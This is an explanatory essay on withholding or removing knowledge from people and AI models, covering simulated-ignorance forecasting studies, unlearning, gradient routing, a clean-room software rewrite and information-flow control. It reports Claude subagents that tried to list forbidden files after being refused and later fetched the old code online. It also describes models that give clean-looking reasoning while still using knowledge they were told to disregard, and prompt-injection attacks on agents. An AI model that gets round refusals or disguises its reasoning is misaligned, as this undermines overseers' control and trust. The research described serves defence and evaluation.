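Even a juror who is willing to disregard a piece of evidence has difficulty doing so, because it affects how she understands everything she hears after it. If she has heard a confession, she may be suspicious of the alibi witness and decide that he is lying. If the judge later excludes the confession, the juror may still distrust the witness.

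### Beliefs that stay apart by accident

People don't always use everything they know. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis thought that his beliefs had been in fragments and that different fragments guided him in different situations, so he never had to use all three beliefs at once.

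Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea into an account of what it is to have information. On their view, a complete description of what someone knows must list the facts and also say which tasks each fact is available for. For example, someone asked for an English word ending in "mt" may be unable to think of one, yet say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". She has the information for the second question but not for the first.

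This looks like a barrier inside a single mind, but people don't choose where their beliefs divide. A judge can't choose to have the settlement demand available for managing the talks and unavailable when she sets the award. The divisions seem to last only while nothing brings the separated beliefs together. Lewis's own beliefs changed as soon as he noticed the conflict. Setting an award is the sort of task that brings a recent demand to mind.

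To check that she isn't using the demand, the judge has to think about it. Wistrich and colleagues report that trying to ignore information sometimes makes it more influential, although the studies disagree about how often this happens.

Accidental divisions within a mind are also unreliable because they can keep a fact from someone who needs it, like the person who wants to think of "dreamt" and can't. Nobody else can inspect such a division, so it wouldn't reassure the other side in a negotiation.

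### Writing the answer down first

If the person who must decide has not yet received the information, a more dependable method is for her to record her judgment before receiving it. Prosecutors do something similar when they record a witness's account before the broadcast of compelled testimony. Forensic scientists have a version called sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysis in 2008.

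A sample from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people, along with faint signals that could be either real DNA or noise. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may be more willing to count a faint signal as real if it matches him. Under sequential unmasking, she works in this order:

1. She interprets the crime-scene sample alone, and records which signals she counts as real and how many people she thinks contributed.
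2. She opens the profiles of people whose DNA she would expect to find anyway, such as the victim.
3. She opens the suspect's profile last, and compares it with the interpretation she has already recorded.

If she changes her interpretation after seeing the suspect's profile, the change is visible in the record and she has to explain it.

In 2011, Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian reported giving 17 analysts the DNA data from a real rape case without telling them the background. The original analysts, who knew that another man had named the suspect as part of a plea bargain, had concluded that they couldn't exclude him as a contributor. Of the 17, only one agreed, twelve excluded him, and four found the data inconclusive. The disagreement shows that the data left a lot of room for judgment. The background may have misled the original analysts, but the experiment doesn't prove this, because laboratories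 also differ in their standards.

The same approach would suit the teacher marking essays. She could mark them with the names covered, hand in the marks, and then uncover the names to see which pupils need help. This way, she never has to ignore the names while marking. The school can also review any changes she later asks to make to the marks. If most of them favour one pupil, that is evidence that knowing the names has influenced her.

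Someone else has to hold the information in the meantime, and someone has to know in advance which judgments need protection. The teacher's recorded marks won't stop a favourite's name from affecting whom she later picks for a prize. The method also can't help a judge who has already learned about the demand at a settlement conference. Wistrich and colleagues conclude that the parties can speak candidly there only if the judge declines to hear any trial that follows.

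Sequential unmasking also works for an AI model, provided the information is something the model is shown. A developer can ask for a house valuation, save the answer, and only then show the model the seller's asking price. Knowledge in the weights is harder to withhold, because the model has it before the first question.

### Telling a model that it is still January 2023

Researchers who study forecasting have a practical reason to want models to disregard what they know. Testing whether a model can predict future elections may take years. Asking about past elections is much quicker, but the model may have read the results in training. Some researchers have tried to simulate an earlier knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text stops, by telling the model to use only what was known before a chosen date. This is called simulated ignorance, to distinguish it from the true ignorance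 of a model whose training stopped before the event.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models forecast when told to disregard an answer and when they don't know it. The researchers gave nine models yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 questions became known before the earliest model's training cutoff, so every model had probably seen them. The answers to another 276 became known after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than all the answers. They asked each model each question three times and averaged the results.

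They scored the forecasts with the Brier score. If a model gives an event probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(p − y)².

Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The measure of leakage was the difference

gap = average score on unknown answers − average score on known answers.

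If the two sets are equally hard and the instruction produces real ignorance, the gap should be about zero.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions whose answers they had probably seen. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that news reports repeat the outcome of an election so often that it is harder for a model to suppress than a company's quarterly figures.

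They also asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering, in the hope that this would make them keep to the date. With the instruction already in place, it made little difference. An automated check found that nearly all the written reasoning avoided mentioning anything after the simulated date. Two examples, both from Google's Gemini models, show how differently a leak can appear:

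- Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, one model answered 100% and cited ratification votes that it wasn't supposed to know about. Anyone reading the reasoning could catch this.
- Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, another reasoned that such ceasefires are rare and that 10–20% might be a rough starting point. It then answered 4%. It may have had good reasons to go lower, or it may have known the outcome, and its reasoning doesn't settle which.

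Three of the nine models had extra training to reason at length before answering. Of their reasoning, 98.8% looked clean, meaning free of forbidden references, compared with 98.2% for the other six. But when all the models wrote out their reasoning, these three had a larger average gap, at 0.097 against 0.067. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra training rewards models both for following instructions and for being right, so a model that knows the answer learns to construct an acceptable argument for it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a difference of 0.6 percentage points in clean reasoning is tiny. The firmer finding is that the scores still showed a leak even though almost all the reasoning looked clean.

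### Whether the later questions were just harder

The gap would mean little if the unknown questions were harder. Li and colleagues looked at the predictions people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks after each question opened. People scored almost the same on both sets, with 0.232 on the earlier one and 0.243 on the later one.

A comparison between two models is more convincing. Questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly or entirely before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On these questions, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136 (lower is better). On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21. DeepSeek did better only where its training data could have included the answers. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at about its own cutoff, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and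 January 2025 for DeepSeek, which a general change in question difficulty would not explain.

The comparison with people doesn't fix one weakness in the design. The simulated date was the same for both sets of questions, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have been predicting at most about 15 months ahead for the earlier set and at least two years ahead for the later one. Distant events are usually harder to predict, so even that model might show some gap. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek avoids this problem because both answered the same questions, but it involves only two models. The leak is therefore probably real, but the 52% figure could be too high.

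The figure could also be too low. A model that knows an answer can hedge to look ignorant, for example by saying 60% instead of 95%. That moves its score towards an ignorant model's. Like the jurors who overcorrect, such a model could close the gap between the two scores completely, even though its answers still depend on what it knows.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives 477 questions, but the description of the data gives 470. The counts for individual models, 201 and 276, add up to 477. The comparison with people lists a gap of 0.13 for the models, but the gaps reported after the instruction are between 0.064 and 0.097. The larger number may be the gap before any instruction, because 52% of 0.13 is about 0.07. These discrepancies don't change the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

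### Pretending not to know

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding about reasoning models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, also told models to behave as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date, but asked questions for which they could specify the answer an uninformed model ought to give. There were three kinds:

| Kind of question | Example | Average success for three models |
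|---|---|---|
| A direct fact | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | about 82.5% |
| The meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | about 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | about 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games. Each model had to choose between 2020 and 2021, and succeeded if the instruction made it switch to the earlier year. Choosing at random would have succeeded half the time, so a success rate of 19.2% means that the models' knowledge strongly influenced their answers. They could suppress a fact when the question named it, but mostly failed to do so when the answer depended on it indirectly. Similarly, if an office removes a client's name from a file but leaves in the travel bookings, the bookings can still identify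 the client.

Models trained to reason did far better on questions like the one about the Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, versus about 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. But in the study by Li and colleagues, reasoning models had the larger gaps.

The two studies probably measure different abilities. A model can answer the question about the Olympics by using the knowledge it is meant to lack. It can recall that the pandemic delayed the Games, work out that nobody in 2018 would have expected this, and answer 2020. A model that reasons well should be good at this kind of pretence. But when a model forecasts an election, it has no correct "ignorant" answer to work out. It has to choose a probability without being influenced by the result, and knowing the result doesn't help.

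Pretending not to know something is enough for some purposes. If a teacher asks a model to play a citizen of 1910, the answers only need to be convincing. But if a bank wants an unbiased valuation, the fact the model was told to disregard must not affect the result, and a model that pretends well may only make any influence harder to detect.

Neither study covers models released in 2026. More capable models may follow the instruction better, but they may also know more about past events and be better at constructing innocent reasons for an answer they already have. Anyone relying on such an instruction should therefore test the model they plan to use. Li and colleagues advise judging by the model's performance, since its reasoning can look clean even when it is using what it was told to disregard.

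Asking an older model whose training stopped before the event is the closest thing to writing the answer down first. That model has no information about the outcome, so nobody has to rely on it to follow an instruction to ignore it. But it also lacks everything else that newer models' training added, and it may forecast worse for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Li and colleagues tested only instructions, and left open whether changing a model's weights could remove its knowledge of the outcome and keep the rest.

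## Removing or isolating knowledge inside an AI model

Telling a model to disregard an election result leaves the result in its weights. A developer who wants a firmer barrier has to change the weights. She can remove the material from the training text, try to train the knowledge away afterwards, or train it into a separate part of the model that she can switch off.

Most research on these methods aims to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, from people who might misuse it. A bank that had trained a model on its deal files could use the same methods to stop one client's confidential information from influencing the model's valuations.

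### Leaving the material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Some learned from ordinary web text, and others from the same text without most of the documents related to biological threats. The filter had up to three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject.
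2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed this check and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories, read the remaining documents and let the harmless ones back in.

In the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the third step and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they tried filtering with and without that step, and the classifier cut the share removed from about 9% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

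A model can score well on a multiple-choice test without having the knowledge being tested. On the standard test of this knowledge, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The models therefore also rated each answer separately, without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on other subjects, common sense or reading comprehension. But these were fairly weak models, and a filter that removes one document in twelve may weaken models in ways that standard tests miss.

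The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments), which was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Those safeguards failed quickly even when the further training used unrelated encyclopedia articles, which is a worry for any company that adapts a model to its own work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, but they think assembling enough good text on a dangerous subject could be a serious obstacle.

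A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions on biological threats, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer who runs the model on its own computers could use this ability by connecting the model to a library of the missing material for trusted users only.

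A developer can also filter by date. A model trained only on text from before 2019 can't have learned that a pandemic delayed the Tokyo Olympics, even indirectly from a hotel's cancellation notice, which a filter for articles about the Olympics would probably miss. But the dates on web pages are unreliable, and an article from 2018 may contain a sentence added in 2021. The developer should therefore check that the model's forecasts get worse at the intended date, as GPT-5.1's did at its cutoff in the forecasting study.

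Filtering training data by date suits a historian or a forecaster better than a bank that wants to remove only one client's information. Testing forecasts from twelve dates requires twelve models, or at least twelve copies saved during a single training run on text in date order.

### Training the knowledge away afterwards

Filtering is little help once a model has learned something. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) traces research on removing knowledge from trained models to privacy rules and the need to delete particular people's data. One early method divided the training data into sections so that a deletion required retraining on only one of them. Even partial retraining is now too expensive for the largest models, and the method works only if the developer divided the data before training.

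Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model. In a common version, the developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. She trains it to make the correct answers in the first set less likely, and at the same time trains it normally on the second set so that it keeps its other abilities. Some methods teach the model to answer "I don't know", and others scramble its internal signals when the forbidden subject comes up.

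A model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only when the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. Courts apply a similar standard to compelled testimony under Kastigar. Yoon and colleagues think that much of what researchers call unlearning is really suppression, and that models score well on the usual tests for not disclosing something, even if they could still use it.

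Researchers can't tell whether an unlearning method changes the right weights unless they know where the knowledge is stored, and in an ordinary model nobody knows that. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They took 1,200 fictitious people from an existing collection, each with an email address, a phone number and other personal details, and divided them into six groups. Training on text about each group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group. The researchers then used three existing methods to remove facts about people in three of the groups.

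Each method was scored on how well its changes singled out the weights holding the unwanted facts. The score is the chance that one of these weights stands out more than a weight that doesn't hold them, so a method that changed weights indiscriminately would get 0.5. At removing email addresses from the smaller of two models, the best method scored 0.515. Judging by its answers, however, the model had forgotten the addresses almost completely. After some further training, a few of the addresses came back, and many more came back with the two other methods.

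Boglioni and colleagues also tested a simple method in which they specified the weights to change. It scored 0.915, and fewer addresses came back than with any other method. This suggests that targeting the right weights makes removal more durable, although the best existing method was just as durable for phone and licence numbers. A developer can't use this approach on an ordinary model because nobody knows which weights to change, and the knowledge may be spread too widely for a list of them to exist.

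Another test looks at the signals inside the model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, start with a model that knows the facts. At one layer, meaning one stage of its calculation, they replace its internal signals with those of the unlearned model. If it can still finish the answer, the unlearned model's signals must have contained the fact. They repeat this with signals from a model that never saw the facts, and compare how far the knowing model's confidence in the right answer falls:

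erasure at that layer = fall with the unlearned model's signals / fall with the ignorant model's signals.

If confidence falls by 1 unit with the unlearned model's signals and by 4 with the ignorant model's, the erasure is 0.25, so most of the knowledge is still there. The full measure averages the layers, giving more weight to those where the ignorant model's signals make the most difference. In a comparison of 20 measures, it was the best at distinguishing models that had seen the facts from models that hadn't, scoring 0.971 where guessing scores 0.5. A common measure based on the wording of the model's answers scored 0.722. However, the measure needs a model trained without the facts, which unlearning is meant to avoid training. It is therefore better for comparing methods in a laboratory than for inspecting one very large model.

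A developer could try to remove knowledge that unlearning has only hidden by training a new model to copy the unlearned model's behaviour. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this with randomly initialised models. The new model learns from the old one's outputs, so it shouldn't pick up anything those outputs no longer reveal. But the copying took as many training updates as the original training, and according to O'Brien and colleagues, the experiments only used models with up to 500 million weights.

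The evidence so far is that unlearning without such copying mostly hides knowledge. These studies measure whether a model can still produce the facts. The bank with the deal files also worries that a client's secrets could still affect a valuation even if the model answers "I don't know" when asked about the client.

### Giving the knowledge its own weights

In the third approach, developers try to keep the knowledge in one place from the start. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token and a program calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. These corrections are called gradients. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of the corrections, depending on which text caused them. If corrections from virology articles can reach only certain weights, the model should store its knowledge of virology there, and the developer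 can later delete those weights.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that is easy to set out. They reserved a small set of weights for biology, and the rest were shared:

- **Text labelled as biology** → all weights help to predict it → only the biology weights change.
- **Text labelled as something else** → the shared weights predict it alone → only the shared weights change.
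- **Unlabelled text** → all weights help to predict it → all weights change.
- **End of training** → the developer sets the biology weights to zero → the shared weights work alone.

The second line trains the shared weights to work on their own. Cloud and colleagues did not include this training, and when they switched off the virology weights in a 700-million-weight model, it became much worse at predicting ordinary text too. They had to retrain it briefly to repair the damage.

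The third line allows for labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it. With gradient routing, the biology weights have already begun to specialize, so they contribute much to predicting the missed article and should receive much of the correction. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they confined corrections for the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal signals. Words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that position, though nobody had routed them there.

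Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes into the shared weights. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to isolate, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they switched off the Spanish weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

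965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although even the largest is tiny by current standards.

They also isolated biology in a larger model, with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took seven times as much training as after a standard unlearning method, and the same amount as after a strict filter. But the model needed about 5% more computing to learn everything else equally well.

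This barrier still leaks by the strict standard of noninterference. The biology weights help predict unlabelled text, including text on other subjects, so they affect the errors the shared weights learn from. Biology knowledge can therefore shape the shared weights even if every biology article is labelled correctly. The measured effect is small, but a developer who can't accept any influence has to leave the material out of the training data.

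Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model with a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A developer who filtered the training data instead would have to train all 16 separately.

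The researchers scored a model's knowledge of a subject by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same level. In a test on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on. It scored 0.61 on a topic about deadlines when that module was off, against 0.65 for a model trained without those stories. Both scores were well above zero because predicting a story about a deadline mostly requires ordinary English. In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between subjects that were on and off generally widened with size. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data for an 800-million-weight model, the removed subjects scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data.

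The modules are not fully isolated. In that 800-million-weight model, Roland and colleagues let about half of the batches of specialist text change the shared weights too, because this makes the model better at the subject when the module is on. A developer could keep specialist text from changing the shared weights, but the model would then be worse at the subject.

She could also train the main model without any specialist text and then add a small adapter (a set of extra weights) for each subject. Adapters did about as well as modules when used one at a time, but generally got worse when several were on at once. Roland and colleagues have not tested how well either approach works after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible where subjects overlap, as with the knowledge needed for vaccines and for biological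 weapons.

A model with separable parts may also suit organizations that can't pool their data. A hospital might want a model to learn from its records without letting them leave the building, and might have to withdraw them when its permission to use them expires. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model for such cases that can include or leave out different data sources depending on who is using it. This resembles a need-to-know rule applied to parts of a model instead of documents.

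### Working out what the developer left out

All these methods require someone to recognize the relevant material, but a model may be able to infer a fact that no single document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*. In one, they further trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. No training example named the city, but the distances together were enough to identify it. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

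The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to infer something complicated, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The experiments also made the task easier than usual, because the further training used only material for that task. In ordinary training text, a few useful hints might be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences.

Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested whether models could use facts from their training to explain something new. The researchers trained GPT-4o on the names and descriptions of invented chatbots, without any examples of their conversations. GPT-4o could then name at least one of the chatbots when shown its typical replies. The paper also describes earlier findings that models can infer what behaviour their own training is teaching them, and that they absorb more from sources that have proved reliable.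 These tests are artificial and don't show how often a model would reconstruct a fact that a developer had filtered out.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models apparently reconstructed little of the withheld knowledge, since they scored no better than chance when they had no alternatives to compare. But a larger model might reconstruct more from the same text, so a developer can't rely on a test of a small one. She should test the finished model for the withheld fact, even if a search of the training text finds no mention of it. If the model has inferred the fact, she can also remove the hints, but for a subject like biological weapons that could mean removing much of ordinary biology.

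### What an outsider can check

If a developer publishes a model's weights and training text, outsiders can search the text, question the model and test how quickly further training brings the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and training data, but not the documents they had removed.

When the developer runs the model on its own computers, it is harder to check that a module is switched off, because the developer could switch it off for the inspection and on again for the negotiation. A thief who copied all the weights would also get the module. Deleting the module before publishing the remaining weights solves both problems for the published copy, provided little of the knowledge has leaked into the shared weights.

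| Method | Does the model keep its broad knowledge? | Can someone lift the barrier? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a subject | Mostly, though harmless documents may go too | Yes, by showing the model the material or, with more effort, by further training | Fairly well, if the developer publishes the weights and the training text |
| Stop at a date | Only up to that date | Yes, in the same ways | Partly, by testing the model on later events |
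| Unlearning | Mostly, with some damage | Often, with modest further training | Poorly, because the model may hide what it still knows |
| A separable part | Yes, for a little extra computing | Immediately, by anyone who controls the part. If the developer has deleted it, about as hard as after filtering | Only if the developer deletes the part or lets outsiders watch the system while it runs |

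## Dividing a task among AI systems that see different things

A developer who can't remove knowledge from a model's weights can still control what she shows it. She can run several instances (separate running copies of one model) and give each only part of the material. A bank could show its merger plan to one instance and ask another, which hasn't seen the plan, to value Company A's shares.

Dividing a task among AI systems that see different things is the AI design closest to an ethical wall. It is better in one respect, because a new instance can start with no memory of earlier work, while a banker who changes desks still remembers it. However, every copy has the same weights, and so the same knowledge from training. The separation can therefore hide a merger that the client agreed to last week, but probably not a program whose code has been public for twenty years.

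### Rewriting a program without having read it

Software companies have long divided work this way to avoid infringing copyright. Futurism's *Devious New AI Tool "Clones" Software* traces the method, called a clean room, to competitors of IBM who wanted to reproduce the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer. One team worked out what IBM's software did and wrote a specification. A second team, which had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from the specification. Copyright protects code but not what the code does, so the second team could match the behaviour of IBM's program without copying its code.

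The teams may communicate only through the specification, and someone has to check that it describes the program without reproducing its code. Two AI instances could divide the work in the same way far more cheaply, but the second instance may have read the original code in training.

This happened with chardet, widely used software that detects how a file's text is encoded. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 from Mozilla code under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to carry the same licence. Dan Blanchard took over maintenance in 2012. In February 2026 he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rewrite it in five days and released the result under the MIT licence, which has far fewer conditions.

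In a statement that the Linux news site LWN quotes, Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they had "ample exposure" to the original code and so had not worked in a clean room.

Blanchard agrees that it wasn't a true clean room. He wrote the requirements himself, after working on the old program for more than a decade. Claude had also seen chardet in training. When he asked it to describe the old program from memory, it explained the overall design well, but it left out several components, got a formula wrong and invented names for things that have none in the code.

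Claude was also exposed to old code during the work, although Blanchard had told it to start from an empty folder and not to look at the existing program. On the first day, a subagent (a further instance that Claude starts for part of a job) tried to list the old files on his computer. He refused permission, and refused again when it tried another command. Two days later, other subagents fetched a 567-line file of the old program from the internet and read all of it. Blanchard points out that Claude had already written the detection code by then, and that he himself wrote 510 of those lines. He had also deliberately shown Claude a few other old files, which he says he wrote almost entirely himself.

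His main defence is based on the finished program. He compared versions 6 and 7 with a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting, and found an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%. The maximum is more useful because adding new material can lower the average even when old code remains. Between versions 5.2 and 6, the average was only 3.3% because he had added so much new material, but the maximum was 80% because the old detection code was still there. He argues that the legal test is whether the new work is substantially similar to the old one, and that a clean room is only a convenient way to prove that it isn't.

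Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the rewrite to use that licence, because as far as he knew nobody had identified any protected material that survived in it (quoted in Willison 2026). Critics think this misses the point. OSnews' *The great license-washing has begun* compares the rewrite to a pupil rewording a classmate's homework, though it concedes that the law is unsettled. Blanchard says no court has yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite.

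The similarity scores are good evidence that Claude didn't copy the old code line by line, but they can't establish that the old code had no influence. Testing that would mean training another model without chardet in its training text and seeing what it wrote. Influence may not matter in a copyright dispute, because anyone may reuse an idea. It would matter a great deal to the bank, whose secret is an idea, because a valuation of Company A could depend on the planned bid without sharing any phrases with the merger file.

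A newer case may come closer to a real clean room. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of programs modelled on seven Adobe applications. A developer reportedly built it with Claude Opus 5.5, using public specifications and observations of how Adobe's software behaves. Adobe doesn't publish the source code of these applications, so Claude is less likely to have read it in training. But Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the project yet knows how much of the code Claude wrote or how far the developer guided it.

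### Labels that travel with the data

Blanchard's instruction failed, but his refusals of permission worked. Information-flow control automates such refusals. It suits AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as programs for reading email or making payments. Each piece of data carries a label, and software outside the model checks the labels before the agent acts.

One kind of label lists who may read the data. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla may read the merger plan, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the client's accounts. Anything the agent writes after reading both gets the label

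{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

If the agent then tries to email its summary to Dev, the software blocks the message.

Another kind of label records whether the data come from a trusted source. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email containing a command to forward the user's mail to a stranger.

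Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that uses both kinds of label. It divides the work between a planner, which can use tools, and an isolated model, which can read untrusted text but has no tools. In their tests, both were instances of the same model. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read her three latest emails and to create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

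1. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES labels the emails untrusted, stores them, and gives the planner only a name that stands for them.
2. The planner asks the isolated model whether the emails contain a meeting request. FIDES allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. The planner looks at the answer. If it is no, the task ends.
4. If it is yes, the planner asks the isolated model to extract the date, time and participants, which FIDES also stores out of the planner's sight.
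5. The planner tells the calendar tool to create an event from the stored details, and FIDES fills them in.

The planner never reads the emails. A malicious email can still trick the isolated model into reporting a meeting that nobody requested, but it can't make that model send anything.

FIDES limits the answer to yes or no, so only one bit gets through. This is a strong defence against hidden instructions, which need more than one bit, but it does little to protect secrets such as a planned bid, which a yes or no can give away.

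Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES when it enforced its rules. With the rules switched off, the planner was free to open untrusted text and act on it, and 21 attacks succeeded. Dividing the work between two instances therefore blocked most of the attacks, but blocking the rest required enforcing the rules.

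The protection meant that the agent completed fewer tasks, even when nobody was attacking it:

| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four kinds of task fell from about 84% to 50%. Some failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

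The perfect security score for FIDES excludes three attacks that the benchmark's own scoring counted as successful, but that Costa and colleagues dismissed after inspecting them. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were correct by design. An office would have to work out for itself which data to distrust, much as a law firm must put the right companies in the same conflict class.

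More importantly for someone protecting a secret, the experiment measured resistance to hidden instructions, not secrecy. FIDES doesn't guarantee noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive because it would stop an agent that had read anything secret from taking almost any action outsiders might see. FIDES blocks direct copying of secret data but doesn't stop observers from inferring secrets from the agent's choices. If an assistant books a meeting with competition lawyers only when a confidential file mentions a bid, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the file.

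### Fewer interruptions, and labels that spread

When the rules block an action, a person can approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that gives the planner the rules so that it can plan around them. Running on GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of the AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 35.1% for an agent without labels that had to ask before every consequential action. With unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA and FIDES both completed about 80%, so PRUDENTIA's main improvement was needing to ask less often.

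PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, she approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. This spares her the fatigue that leads people to click "approve" without reading, but one careless click then covers everything in the email. Kolluri and colleagues offered no similar shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

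Labels also tend to spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model reads its material as one stream of text, which may mix information from several sources. It is hard to tell which source influenced a particular sentence of the output, so the cautious rule is to give everything the model writes the strictest label of anything it has read. An agent that opens one confidential file may then be unable to email anyone outside the office. Similarly, the lawyer in Brewer and Nash's model could write in neither client's files after reading both.

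Dividing the work among more agents helps, because each of them sees less. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this in a simulation that involved no real models. A task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data, and the researchers counted how many calls ended up with a sensitive label. The share fell as they increased the number of agents from 5 to 20. But if every agent can talk directly to every other, n agents have

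n(n − 1) / 2

connections to monitor, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190.

Sending all messages through a central coordinator requires far fewer connections, but the coordinator then receives information from every side of the barrier and picks up every label that passes through it. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, this arrangement raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread of labels. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no layout prevents it entirely, so a person or program also needs the authority to remove a label when the information is safe to release, which creates another place where the barrier can leak.

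### Keeping a medical history out of a loan application

Labels that list permitted readers are too crude for a personal assistant, because the same recipient may be entitled to a fact for one purpose and not for another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses this problem. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that, under this theory, whether sharing information respects privacy depends on the type of information, its sender, recipient and subject, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor may describe a patient's illness to a specialist but not to the patient's landlord.

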